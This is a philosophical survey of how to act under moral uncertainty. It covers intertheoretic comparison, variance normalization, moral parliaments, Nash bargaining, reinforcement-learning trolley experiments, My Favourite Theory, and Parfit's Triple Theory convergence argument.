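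Carr's proposal resembles the case with a solution in having only one actual moral utility function, but one function is not enough. The host has only one guest, and thinks coffee is worth either 2 or 0.5 to him if tea is worth 1. If she took coffee as her unit, tea would be worth either 0.5 or 2, and she would make tea. Switching units halves all the numbers on one of her hypotheses and doubles them on the other, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every difference by the same number. So the choice of scale is harmless only if the person has settled what stays the same across her hypotheses. If the guest has drunk tea with her for years and she knows how much he enjoys it, she has a reason to use tea as the unit.

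A person could also avoid the reversal by taking the geometric mean of the ratios instead of averaging amounts. If helping is worth twice as much as keeping the promise on one theory and half as much on another, equally reliable theory, the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1. Her best estimate is then that the two acts matter equally, whichever she uses as the unit. This works for estimates, but maximizing expected value requires the ordinary average of the possible values, which is still 1.25 with either unit. The difficulty shrinks as the theories come closer together. If the ratio were either 1.1 or 1 ÷ 1.1, the ordinary average would be about 1.005, and the choice of unit would hardly matter.

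### Total and average happiness

The effect can be enormous when theories differ a great deal. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* considers someone who is sure that only happiness matters but doesn't know whether to rank outcomes by total or average happiness. She can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness. The change would be an improvement on the total view but make things worse on the average view.

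The total and average views agree completely about worlds with only one person, where the total and the average are the same, so it seems natural to use these worlds to set a common unit for comparing the views. With that unit, someone unsure which view is right should increase the population unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden calls this result crazy.

Sepielli once proposed a more general way to find a unit. If two theories agree about the relative sizes of the gaps between three outcomes, we can treat the gaps themselves as equal on both theories. Hedden objects that this leads to contradictions. The total and average views agree about the relative gaps between one-person worlds, but they also agree about the relative gaps between worlds where two people are equally happy. In a two-person world, raising everyone's happiness by one unit adds 2 to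 the total and 1 to the average. Treating those gaps as equal therefore doubles the weight of the average view. (Sepielli has since given up the proposal.)

The same thing happens with larger worlds:

| Number of people in the anchor worlds | Confidence in the average view above which she should not increase the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion | 67% |
| 24 billion | 33% |

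Anchoring to a world of 6 billion people leads to more sensible advice than anchoring to a world of one, and the larger world is closer to the circumstances in which people form their moral judgements. But neither theory gives population size a special role that would make one of these anchors correct.

### Shared commitments

Some philosophers use what the theories have in common to compare them. Jacob Ross suggests finding two possibilities that the theories don't disagree about and using the difference in value between them as the unit. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends a related method that requires the theories to value the same thing for the same reasons. This is stricter than Sepielli's proposal, since two theories can agree by coincidence about the relative sizes of some differences in value.

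Tarsney's main example is Clara, who is certain that people should bring about the best consequences and that pleasure is good in itself. She doesn't know whether beauty is too. On one theory, in which she has credence p, only pleasure matters. On the other, beauty also matters. If we measure pleasure in hedons and define an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is as good as one hedon on the second theory, the expected value of an option is

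hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Suppose p is 0.6, and Clara can produce either 10 hedons and 2 aesthetons or 9 hedons and 30 aesthetons. The first option is worth 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8 and the second 9 + 0.4 × 30 = 21, so she should choose the second. She can make this calculation because both her theories include pleasure. Hudson used the same numbers for a choice between pleasure and self-realization, where he thought no calculation was possible.

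This assumes that a hedon is equally valuable on both theories, and Tarsney describes a case where it might not be. Clara might believe in the pleasure theory only if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and in the other theory only if morality consists in pursuing whatever people value. Both theories would still value pleasure, but for such different reasons that she would have no obvious reason to think it equally valuable on both.

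If Clara were sure that both pleasure and beauty matter but unsure of the exchange rate between them, she could use either as her anchor, and the reversal from the elephant example would return. Tarsney hopes that in such cases the reasons behind the theories will show which value stays the same. Simone, for example, is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that counts the interests of people below some threshold of well-being twice as much as those of people above it. It isn't obvious whether that theory gives more weight to the badly off than utilitarianism does or less weight to everyone else. The badly off get more weight if the explanation is that deprivation is bad in itself, in addition to the suffering it causes, but everyone else gets less if the explanation is that people who have enough can no longer demand equal concern from others.

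Even if no explanation settles the matter, Simone can limit the range. It's plausible that the badly off count for at least as much on the threshold theory as on utilitarianism, and that other people count for no more than they do on utilitarianism. The badly off then count for between one and two times as much as on utilitarianism. Suppose she has equal credence in the two theories and can give either 10 units of well-being to someone below the threshold or a larger benefit to someone above it. At the low end of the range, she should help the better-off person if the benefit is more than 13.3 units, and at the high end if it's more than 15. So she knows what to do unless the benefit is between 13.3 and 15 units.

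Tarsney adds that theories can share a rule for handling risk instead of a value. For example, David is certain that there are absolute moral rules, and that an act is forbidden if it has more than a 50% chance of breaking one. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but he doesn't know whether Thomas is an innocent threat or whether morality forbids killing innocent threats. If he has 80% credence in the first and 60% in the second, and they are independent, the killing has a 48% chance of breaking an absolute rule. That is just low enough to permit it, and David doesn't have to decide how wrong it would be.

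### Carr's objection to pairwise agreement

Hudson's pleasure and self-realization theories have no value in common, but Tarsney thinks a third theory can sometimes connect such a pair. If a person also has some credence in a theory on which both pleasure and self-realization matter, that theory's exchange rate between them can be used for all three theories, even if she thinks the third is almost certainly false. Tarsney argues that the principles of rational choice and the person's credence in the third theory justify the comparison, so the theory doesn't have to be true.

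Carr objects that once there are three theories, comparisons based on what each pair shares can contradict each other. The following invented figures show the value of one unit of each good under each of three theories.

| Theory | Pleasure | Beauty | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Theories A and B both value pleasure, and their scores for it already match. Theories B and C both value knowledge, but to make their scores for it match, we have to double all of C's scores. A and C both value beauty, so their scores for it should match too, but beauty is now worth 2 on C and 1 on A. Each agreement looks like a reasonable basis for comparison, yet no choice of units makes all three pairs of scores match.

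Tarsney allows for this by requiring the exchange rates to be consistent. That avoids the contradiction, but it leaves someone who partly believes all three theories without a method. Aboodi suggests making the comparisons depend on the person's evidence, not just on what the theories have in common. Inti, for example, kept the badness of her frustration constant because her evidence supported doing so. Someone considering A, B and C can't have good evidence that all three goods keep the same value, since that is impossible. If her evidence supports this only for pleasure and knowledge, then A and C disagree about how valuable beauty is.

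On the approximation view, she could also treat the three agreements as imperfect measurements. A surveyor whose measured angles for a triangular field don't quite add up to 180° assumes her measurements are slightly off and spreads the discrepancy over the three angles. In the example, going round the three theories produces a discrepancy of a factor of 2, so she could treat each comparison as off by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. This would be a reasonable compromise if she trusted the three agreements about equally and thought none of them exact.

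### Theories with little in common

None of this helps much in comparing utilitarianism with an absolute ban on killing the innocent. Tarsney grants that groups of theories with enough in common to allow comparison may be few and small. He suggests that if these two theories can't be compared, someone torn between them may have to guess which kind of theory is right and weigh only the versions of that kind.

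Still, some comparisons between very different theories seem obvious. Tarsney imagines someone evenly divided between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley. Doing so would save another innocent person and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. On utilitarianism, the two lives cancel out, so the only reason to push is to prevent the damage to the car. The killing is surely more wrong on Kantianism than preventing that damage is good on utilitarianism. But this only sets a lower limit on how much the killing counts.

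Another possible anchor is blame. In later work, Sepielli suggests that if two theories recommend similar blame for an act, the reasons against it are about equally strong on both. Hedden objects that theories can disagree about blame for unrelated reasons. For example, a theory could imply that murder is very wrong but that nobody deserves blame for anything, because nobody has the kind of free will that blame requires.

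Jacob Ross also proposes working backwards from judgements about what it would be rational to do. Suppose someone is choosing between veal and a vegetarian wrap, and is unsure whether to accept Singer's theory or a traditional one on which the veal is slightly better. Saying that the difference between the dishes is a hundred times as large on Singer's theory partly means that she should order the wrap if her credence in that theory is above about 1%. So if she can tell at what credence she should switch to the wrap, she can calculate the exchange rate between the two theories.

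Hedden thinks this is circular if the aim is to find out what uncertain people should do, because it starts from judgements about that. It could still help a person make her judgements consistent. Stefan Riedener has proved that if those judgements and the theories satisfy the standard axioms of decision theory, some choice of units makes the judgements fit the expected sum. But Hedden has few intuitions about what people torn between theories should do, except in extreme cases, and suspects that most readers are the same.

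Judgements about fairly extreme cases may be enough to give a useful range. Suppose the diner is confident that she should order the wrap if she has 5% credence in Singer's theory, and the veal if she has only 0.1%. The first judgement implies that the difference between the dishes is more than 19 times as large on Singer's theory, because 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The second implies that it is less than 999 times as large. If her actual credence is 10%, she should order the wrap wherever the true figure lies in that range. If it is 1%, she should order the wrap only if the figure is above 99, and she can't tell from these two judgements whether it is.

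## Giving each theory a share of influence

Anchor cases and shared commitments help only when two theories value something equally. Another approach, which doesn't require this, sets each theory's unit so that its influence depends only on the person's credence in it. Unlike rankings, this approach takes account of how much better one option is than another on each theory.

The main reason to give each theory a share of influence is a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) describes someone with 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life has the same value on both views, the second view settles almost every choice about lying, even when a lie would save billions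 of people.

### Equal best and worst options

Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that in each decision the best option should count as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. We can do this by rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1. In Carr's vegan example, going vegan then has an expected score of 0.01 and staying non-vegan has 0.99, so the person should keep eating meat, however bad that is on the theory that favors going vegan.

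Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. When only two options are available, each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the rule picks whichever option has the majority of the person's credence behind it. Such majorities can form a cycle, as they did for the manager choosing whom to hire. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method that sets the units separately in each decision has this problem.

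Such methods also treat every decision as equally important on every theory, even though whether to tell a lie may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kantianism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set the units once, across all the decisions a person might ever face, weighting each decision by how probable she would have thought it before having any evidence. This calculation is impossible in practice. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that people may need a simpler rule for everyday use.

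Equalising the best and worst options gives strange results even then. Suppose a woman has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Lying is among the worst options on the absolutist theory, so it counts as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

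### Equal variance

Sepielli also thought it arbitrary to equalise the best and worst scores rather than, say, the best and the average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for equalising the variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. If μ is the average of a theory's scores for n options, then

σ² = [(CW(A₁) − μ)² + … + (CW(Aₙ) − μ)²] ÷ n

adjusted score of A = (CW(A) − μ) ÷ σ

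where σ² is the variance and σ the standard deviation. Changing a theory's unit or its zero point leaves the adjusted scores the same, so it no longer matters which scale we started with.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) uses two theories to score the options in a simulated trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for ten people, and a bystander can push a large man in front of it, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the bystander causes and treats pushing the man as especially bad.

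| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Adjusted utilitarian | Adjusted deontological | Average, equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Switching has the highest average, although it is not the best option on either theory. It remains the best choice as long as the person's credence in utilitarianism is between 23% and 88%. But this example sets the units within a single decision, which hides how much is at stake. If there were 1,000 people on the track instead of ten, doing nothing would still get an adjusted utilitarian score of −1.41.

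Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two main arguments for equal variance. The first is that a theory has no influence on a decision if it gives every option the same score, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory, treating its scores for n options as the coordinates of a point. The straight-line distance is √n × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. However, other ways of measuring distance support other methods, including equal ranges.

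Their second argument concerns how much a tiny increase in a person's credence in a theory would improve her decisions by that theory's own standard. If nothing is known in advance to favour one option over another, equal variance is the only method that makes this improvement the same for every theory. In the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, however, a collaborator on this research judged that the search for a principled way to rescale each theory separately had in a certain sense failed.

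Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, suggests distributing the same total score over the options for every theory. Low stakes can then be represented by an almost even distribution. But the shares depend on where a theory's zero point is set. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 become shares of 0%, 33% and 67%, while scores of 100, 105 and 110 become 32%, 33% and 35%, although both sets represent the same cardinal theory equally well.

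### A parliament of theories

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability a person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what they decide. If she gives 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism, the view that she should only pursue her own interests, the egoists have a large majority. Bostrom still expects them to make some concessions on what matters most to the utilitarians. She might give part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

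A 90% majority has no obvious reason to concede anything. In Bostrom's solution, the delegates believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this idea as proportional-chances voting in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

Suppose each group of delegates rates the options from 0 to 1. The egoists give 1 to living selfishly, 0 to giving everything away, and 0.95 to making a modest donation. The utilitarians rate them 0, 1 and 0.4. If everyone votes for their favourite, the lottery has an expected rating of 0.9 for the egoists and 0.1 for the utilitarians. Both groups do better if everyone votes for the donation, so they have a reason to agree on it.

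Newberry and Ord also consider Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates' welfare matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare matters, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. The pie is permissible on her most credible view, while the clams are most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate would object to it strongly. That choice seems sensible, but their prediction is a guess about how imaginary delegates would negotiate.

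If the parliament votes on each decision separately, it can make cyclical choices, as Lockhart's rule can. It can also make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series, because delegates can't concede one issue in return for winning another. A single vote on all the decisions in a person's life would avoid both problems, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about which decisions to put to the parliament.

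### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the negotiation precise by leaving out the voting. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It requires a disagreement point, which represents what each side would get if the bargaining failed. If dᵢ is the score of the disagreement point on theory Tᵢ, the person should choose the option A that maximises

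(CW₁(A) − d₁)^C(T₁) × (CW₂(A) − d₂)^C(T₂) × …

This needs no common unit. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the same option still wins.

In the trolley example, suppose each theory would get its worst option if the bargaining failed. That gives the disagreement point a utilitarian score of −10 and a deontological score of −4.

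| Option | Utilitarian gain | Deontological gain | Product, equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 8 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Again, the person should switch. Even when Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let her choose lotteries between options, she should switch as long as her credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 89%, which is almost the same range as for equal variance.

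But the result depends heavily on the disagreement point. If failing to agree meant doing nothing, any agreement would have to be at least as good as doing nothing according to both theories. Doing nothing is the best option according to the deontological theory, so the person would have to let ten people die, even with 99% credence in utilitarianism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that for theories, unlike people, there isn't obviously any fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They compare several disagreement points to see which gives the most satisfactory results.

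The method also ignores the stakes in some simple cases. If there are only two options and each theory would get its worse option if bargaining failed, the solution is a lottery whose chances match the person's credences in the theories. In Carr's example, the solution is to go vegan with a probability of 1%, whether staying non-vegan scores −1000 or −1 on the first theory. The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, while the version published in 2024 leaves the question open.

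In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Plant explores a variant that gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. This works naturally for a charity budget, which she can divide, but it's less clear how it would apply to a trolley problem.

### Trolley problems in a simulated world

Ecoffet and Lehman tested two of these ideas with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest scores. They built small grid worlds where a trolley moves one square at a time and the program controls a figure who can reach a switch or push a large man onto the track. The scores came from the utilitarian and deontological theories, and they varied the credences and the number of people in danger.

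In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program and an equal budget of votes, which the method scales by credence. The programs spend their budgets on actions they favour or oppose, each trying to get the best results by its own theory. (The name refers to another of Nash's ideas, an equilibrium in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.)

This method failed in two ways. When the only options were to flick a switch or do nothing, the theory with more credence always determined the choice, no matter how many people were on the track, because each program had an incentive to spend its whole budget even when little was at stake. When pushing the man was also possible, the figure almost never chose the compromise of flicking the switch, because slightly more credence was enough for a theory's top-ranked option to win.

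Both failures depended partly on how much information the programs had. The programs sometimes saved votes for a second trolley problem if they weren't told how many people it would involve, and the results became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. They sometimes compromised if they were trained without information about which theory they would face.

The second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by using each theory's actual scores. It puts the scores on a common scale using their average variance across the situations the figure can encounter, so a decision with more lives at stake still counts for more. It was sensitive to the stakes in the first problem and found the compromise in the second.

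Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harms a huge number of people and is worst on both theories. Nobody would choose this option, but adding it made doing nothing win more often. Suppose flicking the switch harms one person and doing nothing harms ten, and each theory's scores are scaled using only the options in this decision. Without the doomsday option, the agent should flick the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With it, the threshold rises to 77%, because doomsday's utilitarian score of −300 makes the spread of utilitarian scores so large that the difference between one victim and ten looks small. Nash voting didn't have this problem, though its training was often unstable.

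These experiments are good evidence of how the methods behave, because the failures were clear and have simple explanations. But the experimenters chose the scores themselves and had no independent standard of right action, so the results are not evidence of which method gives the morally best advice.

### Fairness and accuracy

The usual argument for these methods treats theories like people with competing claims. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that you can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They disagree among themselves about whether equal influence bears on how theories really compare. But they think giving theories equal influence may still be a good way to avoid fanaticism, or to make decisions when there is no true comparison.

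The objection is very strong on the approximation view, because theories are then more like witnesses than like friends choosing a restaurant. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants can reasonably compromise on a third, but if one witness saw a lost child turn left and another saw her turn right, it would be foolish to search straight ahead to be fair to both. Switching the trolley might still be the best choice, but only because both theories' scores suggest that it isn't far from the best option.

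The delegates' bargaining is even harder to justify as a way of weighing evidence. Suppose the utilitarian delegates trade their influence over promises for more influence over charity. The person then ignores what utilitarianism indicates about promises and trusts it more about charity, without having learned anything new about its reliability there.

Equal variance is easier to defend, because it is the right method under certain assumptions. Suppose each theory's scores are the true values plus errors, expressed in that theory's own unit. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes the unit. Weighting the theories equally then gives the best estimate of any weighted average if the theories are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated to the true values, and those errors are either independent or equally correlated between every pair of theories. The options used to calculate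 the variance must also be representative of the decisions the person will face.

The assumption of equal accuracy matters most. We can measure a theory's accuracy by the correlation between its scores and the true values, which is 1 if they match perfectly apart from the scale and 0 if they are unrelated. A correlation has no unit, so the theory and the ideal morality don't need to share one. If r is a theory's correlation with the truth, and the errors are independent, the best weight for its adjusted scores is proportional to r ÷ (1 − r²). A theory with a correlation of 0.9 should get about five times as much weight as one with 0.6. The table shows how well different estimates correlate with the truth.

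| Accuracy of the two theories | More accurate theory alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

When two theories are equally accurate, giving them equal weight is clearly better than following only one. But when one is much more accurate, equal weights are worse than following that one alone. If one theory has an accuracy of 0.9, the other needs an accuracy of about 0.75 before equal weights help.

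The methods in this section would usually weight theories by credence instead of equally. This doesn't solve the problem, because if a person is sure a theory is false, it would get no delegates, however accurate it was. If she has no idea which theories are more accurate, she could reasonably weight them equally, but her reason would be lack of evidence, not fairness.

Considering a theory's accuracy also provides a different answer to fanaticism. Suppose a theory has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and scores a lie 30 standard deviations below the average option. If the errors follow a bell curve, she should estimate that the lie is 3 standard deviations worse than average. If she thinks the theory is especially unreliable when it gives extreme scores, she should discount the score further.

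In *Accounting for Context* (2025), Szabo and Modgil apply a similar idea to artificial agents. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a store of scarce insulin. Saving the insulin might save more lives, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether more insulin will arrive, so they give less weight to the utilitarian evaluation of saving it. This adjustment can have the odd result that one action comes out ahead of another that every theory ranks higher. They don't think this is necessarily a mistake, because ignoring differences in reliability can also be misleading.

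### My Favourite Theory

The extreme case of unequal influence is My Favourite Theory, the view that a person should follow the theory she finds most credible. Newberry and Ord compare it to a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this view in 2014. They think theories can't be compared, and following only one makes comparison unnecessary. It also avoids cyclical choices, provided that the favourite theory ranks options consistently.

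One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single theory. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so egoism is her favourite theory, and following it may require her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two versions count as the same theory if she is certain that she will never face a choice where their prescriptions differ. This helps when the differences are purely theoretical, but the ten versions remain separate if she thinks she might face even one choice where they disagree.

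My Favourite Theory also ignores how much is at stake according to the other theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less extreme rule for theories that already share a scale: choose the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. A theory with 1% credence then can't dominate by giving extreme scores. But a theory with more than half of the person's credence always decides the outcome, as it would under My Favourite Theory.

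On the approximation view, following one theory can be the right policy if it is the most reliable, which need not mean the most credible, and the others add no useful information. This happened in the calibration example when one theory's error was the other's plus extra noise. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 and independent errors, the second theory adds some information, but the improvement from 0.90 to 0.91 may not be worth the effort of consulting it. Choosing by reliability also removes the problem of the ten versions of utilitarianism, because dividing a theory into versions divides the credence in it, but each version can be as reliable as the original.

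## Parfit's argument that rival theories converge

People only need to combine theories where the theories disagree. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong. His argument is the best-known case for thinking that rival theories approximate the same morality. According to McNaughton and Rawling's *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, Parfit originally called the book *Climbing the Mountain* and saw the agreement as encouraging evidence that he was on the right track.

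Parfit also had a reason to want agreement. He thought that if equally able philosophers disagree about morality, and none has reason to think the others are more likely to be wrong, they can't rationally keep their beliefs. Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, suggests that this worry motivates the whole project.

### Repairing Kant's formula

One version of Kant's Categorical Imperative forbids acting on a maxim (the policy or principle behind an act) unless one could rationally will that everyone act on it. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, lectures that contain an earlier version of the argument, Parfit (2002) changes this formula in two ways.

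Parfit first drops the maxims from the formula. An egoist's maxim is "Do whatever would be best for me", and he couldn't rationally will that everyone act on it, because other people's selfishness would harm him. If he saves someone's life to get a reward, he acts on that maxim, so the original formula implies that saving the life was wrong. Parfit thinks an act's wrongness depends on what the person is intentionally doing, regardless of the policy behind it.

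Parfit's second change, following a suggestion by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is to ask what everyone could rationally will, not just the person acting. During segregation, a white hotel owner who turned away black guests could happily will that every hotel owner do the same, since they already did and nobody would ever turn him away. Kant's formula therefore doesn't rule out his conduct. Parfit's version also takes into account what the people turned away could rationally will. Setiya (2018), in *Wrong-making Reasons*, quotes the 2011 wording: "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will."

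Parfit calls this the Kantian Contractualist Formula. To apply it, each person imagines that she alone can choose which principles everyone will accept. Unlike delegates in a moral parliament, these people don't have to reach an agreement, so nobody can hold out for better terms.

### The argument in steps

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
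2. People who know all the relevant facts can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone has sufficient reason to choose the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. Parfit calls these principles optimific.
4. There are no significantly different principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
5. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles, which is what rule consequentialists believe.
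6. These are very likely also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is Scanlon's test of right and wrong.

The argument relies on Parfit's view of reasons, which he illustrates with an earthquake. Rescuers can save either one person's leg or a stranger's life. Parfit thinks the person whose leg is at risk could rationally choose either, since she has strong reasons to care about herself but also reasons to care about others. The stranger couldn't rationally choose to die for someone else's leg, so saving the life is the only option both could rationally choose.

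Steps 3 and 4 apply the same reasoning to everyone. Suppose a woman called Blue would die young under the optimific principles, while three million other people would die young under the alternative. Even if Blue gives each stranger's life only a millionth of the weight she gives her own, their lives together count for three times as much as hers. She therefore has sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles, though she might also rationally choose the alternative. The three million couldn't rationally choose the alternative, because it would be worse for them and also worse for millions of others. (Principles that are nearly optimific might pass too, so Parfit allows for them.)

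"Best" here means what everyone has most reason to want from an impartial point of view, which need not be the greatest total well-being. Suppose some people can share goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, and the total benefit is the same however the goods are divided. An act utilitarian would allow them to give one person nothing. Parfit argues that no one could rationally choose a principle that gave them less than an equal share, so only a principle of equal shares passes the Kantian formula's test. He concludes that the formula supports consequentialism but counts against utilitarianism.

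### Scanlon's test and the Triple Theory

In the 2002 lectures, Parfit left open whether Scanlon's test might support different principles. By 2011 he thought it would support the same ones if Scanlon changed two of his claims, and Parfit (2017) explains these changes in *Responses*. One of these claims was that people can't reject a principle by pointing out how many of them it would burden. But suppose doctors can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand others five more years each. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favoured the one person, because together they would lose 5,000 years.

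The second change concerns policies that make things go worse without making anyone worse off. An energy policy might greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries while changing which people are born. The people living then would not be worse off, because under a different policy they would never have existed. Parfit thinks people could still reject a principle permitting such a policy because the policy would make things go much worse.

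Parfit's Triple Theory combines the three tests by holding that an act is wrong just when it violates principles that would make things go best, that are the only ones everyone could rationally will, and that nobody could reasonably reject. Adapting a phrase of John Stuart Mill's, Parfit wrote that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". In the London Review of Books' review of *On What Matters*, the climbers are Kant and the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, and the summit is still far off by either route. That version is closer to the approximation view, because it allows that both theories may still contain serious errors.

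### Which theories meet

Classical utilitarianism isn't one of the three theories, because it judges each act directly by its results. Parfit, following Sidgwick, thinks things would probably go worse if everyone accepted a principle of always doing what makes things go best. For example, people would avoid hospitals if everyone thought surgeons should kill healthy people for their organs whenever this saved more lives. Baumann notes that Parfit later brought some forms of act consequentialism closer to the other theories, but thinks Parfit ultimately rejected it.

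Ross's list of duties isn't one of the three theories that Parfit argues converge, although the optimific principles might turn out to resemble it. Even Kant's own theory agrees with the other two only after Parfit revises it. The argument therefore provides little evidence about the reliability of the theories people usually consult. For example, Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer, and the agreement between Parfit's revised formula and the other two theories doesn't support that verdict.

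Parfit was open about looking for the best versions of the theories, whether or not they were faithful to the originals. In 2017 he compared giving up part of Kant's view to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers. Many Kantians had concluded that the Formula of Universal Law could not be made to work, and he thought his changes rescued it.

Other repairs lead to different principles. In Rawls's test, people don't know their own place in society. If they assumed an equal chance of being anyone, they would choose to make average well-being as high as possible. Rawls thought they should instead make the worst position as good as possible. But suppose a woman, Green, could live to 25 while a thousand others lived to 80, or she could live to 26 while the others lived only to 30. Rawls's reasoning implies that Green should get the extra year, even though the others would lose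 50,000 years in total. Parfit objects that this is clearly wrong, and Rawls agreed that his reasoning was too extreme for questions like this.

It is reasonable to reject a formula because it gives bad results, but if a philosopher revises several theories until each fits his moral judgements, the theories will tend to agree with one another. For example, Parfit's changes to Scanlon's view let people appeal to the number of people affected and to how well things go overall, which consequentialists already thought important. Parfit argued for both changes, but his arguments rest on judgements about cases, and consequentialists already shared those judgements.

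The theories also share premises. All three formulas depend on Parfit's view of reasons, and people applying the Kantian one may not use their beliefs about which acts are wrong. Parfit says it is not surprising that impartiality and his view of reasons lead to consequentialism. The theories' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among theories with independent errors. If people have reason only to pursue their own interests, step 3 fails. Someone with 60% credence in Parfit's view of reasons therefore can't be more than 60% confident that his argument is sound, however many theories it brings together.

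Step 3 needs very little from that view, since it is hard to deny that strangers matter at least a millionth as much as oneself. Step 4 needs the stronger claim that nobody who would lose under some alternative could rationally choose that alternative for the sake of something else she valued, such as not being used for other people's benefit.

### Scanlon, Herman and Wood

The second volume of *On What Matters* includes comments by four philosophers and Parfit's replies. Scanlon objects that Parfit reverses Kant's order of explanation. Kant starts from what rationality requires and derives reasons from it, whereas Parfit starts from reasons and uses them to decide what people could rationally will. Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar, calls the result a hybrid theory with "a strongly consequentialist cast".

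Parfit could answer that he is studying what Kant's principles imply, which may differ from what Kant believed. This works if the only question is which theory is best. But if Scanlon and Herman are right, Kantianism itself doesn't converge with consequentialism, even though Parfit has shown that a theory built from some Kantian ideas does.

Allen Wood, another Kant scholar, criticises Parfit's use of trolley problems. He thinks they leave out the rights and entitlements people have in real situations, and encourage the assumption that value belongs mainly to states of affairs. Parfit replies that most philosophers who use these cases, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm, do so to argue against consequentialism. He is right, but this doesn't fully answer Wood's concern. In the convergence argument, people choose principles largely by comparing how well things would go, and a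 Kantian may think respect for persons has a different kind of importance.

### Wolf's mountain range

The fourth commentator, Susan Wolf, objects that Parfit's reading of Kant abandons respect for autonomy, which often forbids treating people in ways they don't actually consent to, even if they could rationally have consented. Parfit replies that it doesn't, and suggests adding a principle that everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

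Wolf's commentary, "Hiking the Range", also questions whether there is only one mountain and suggests there may be a range. She thinks Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism each capture something important about value, and that it is unwise to merge them. The theories treat different features of life as morally significant, and they describe some of the same features differently.

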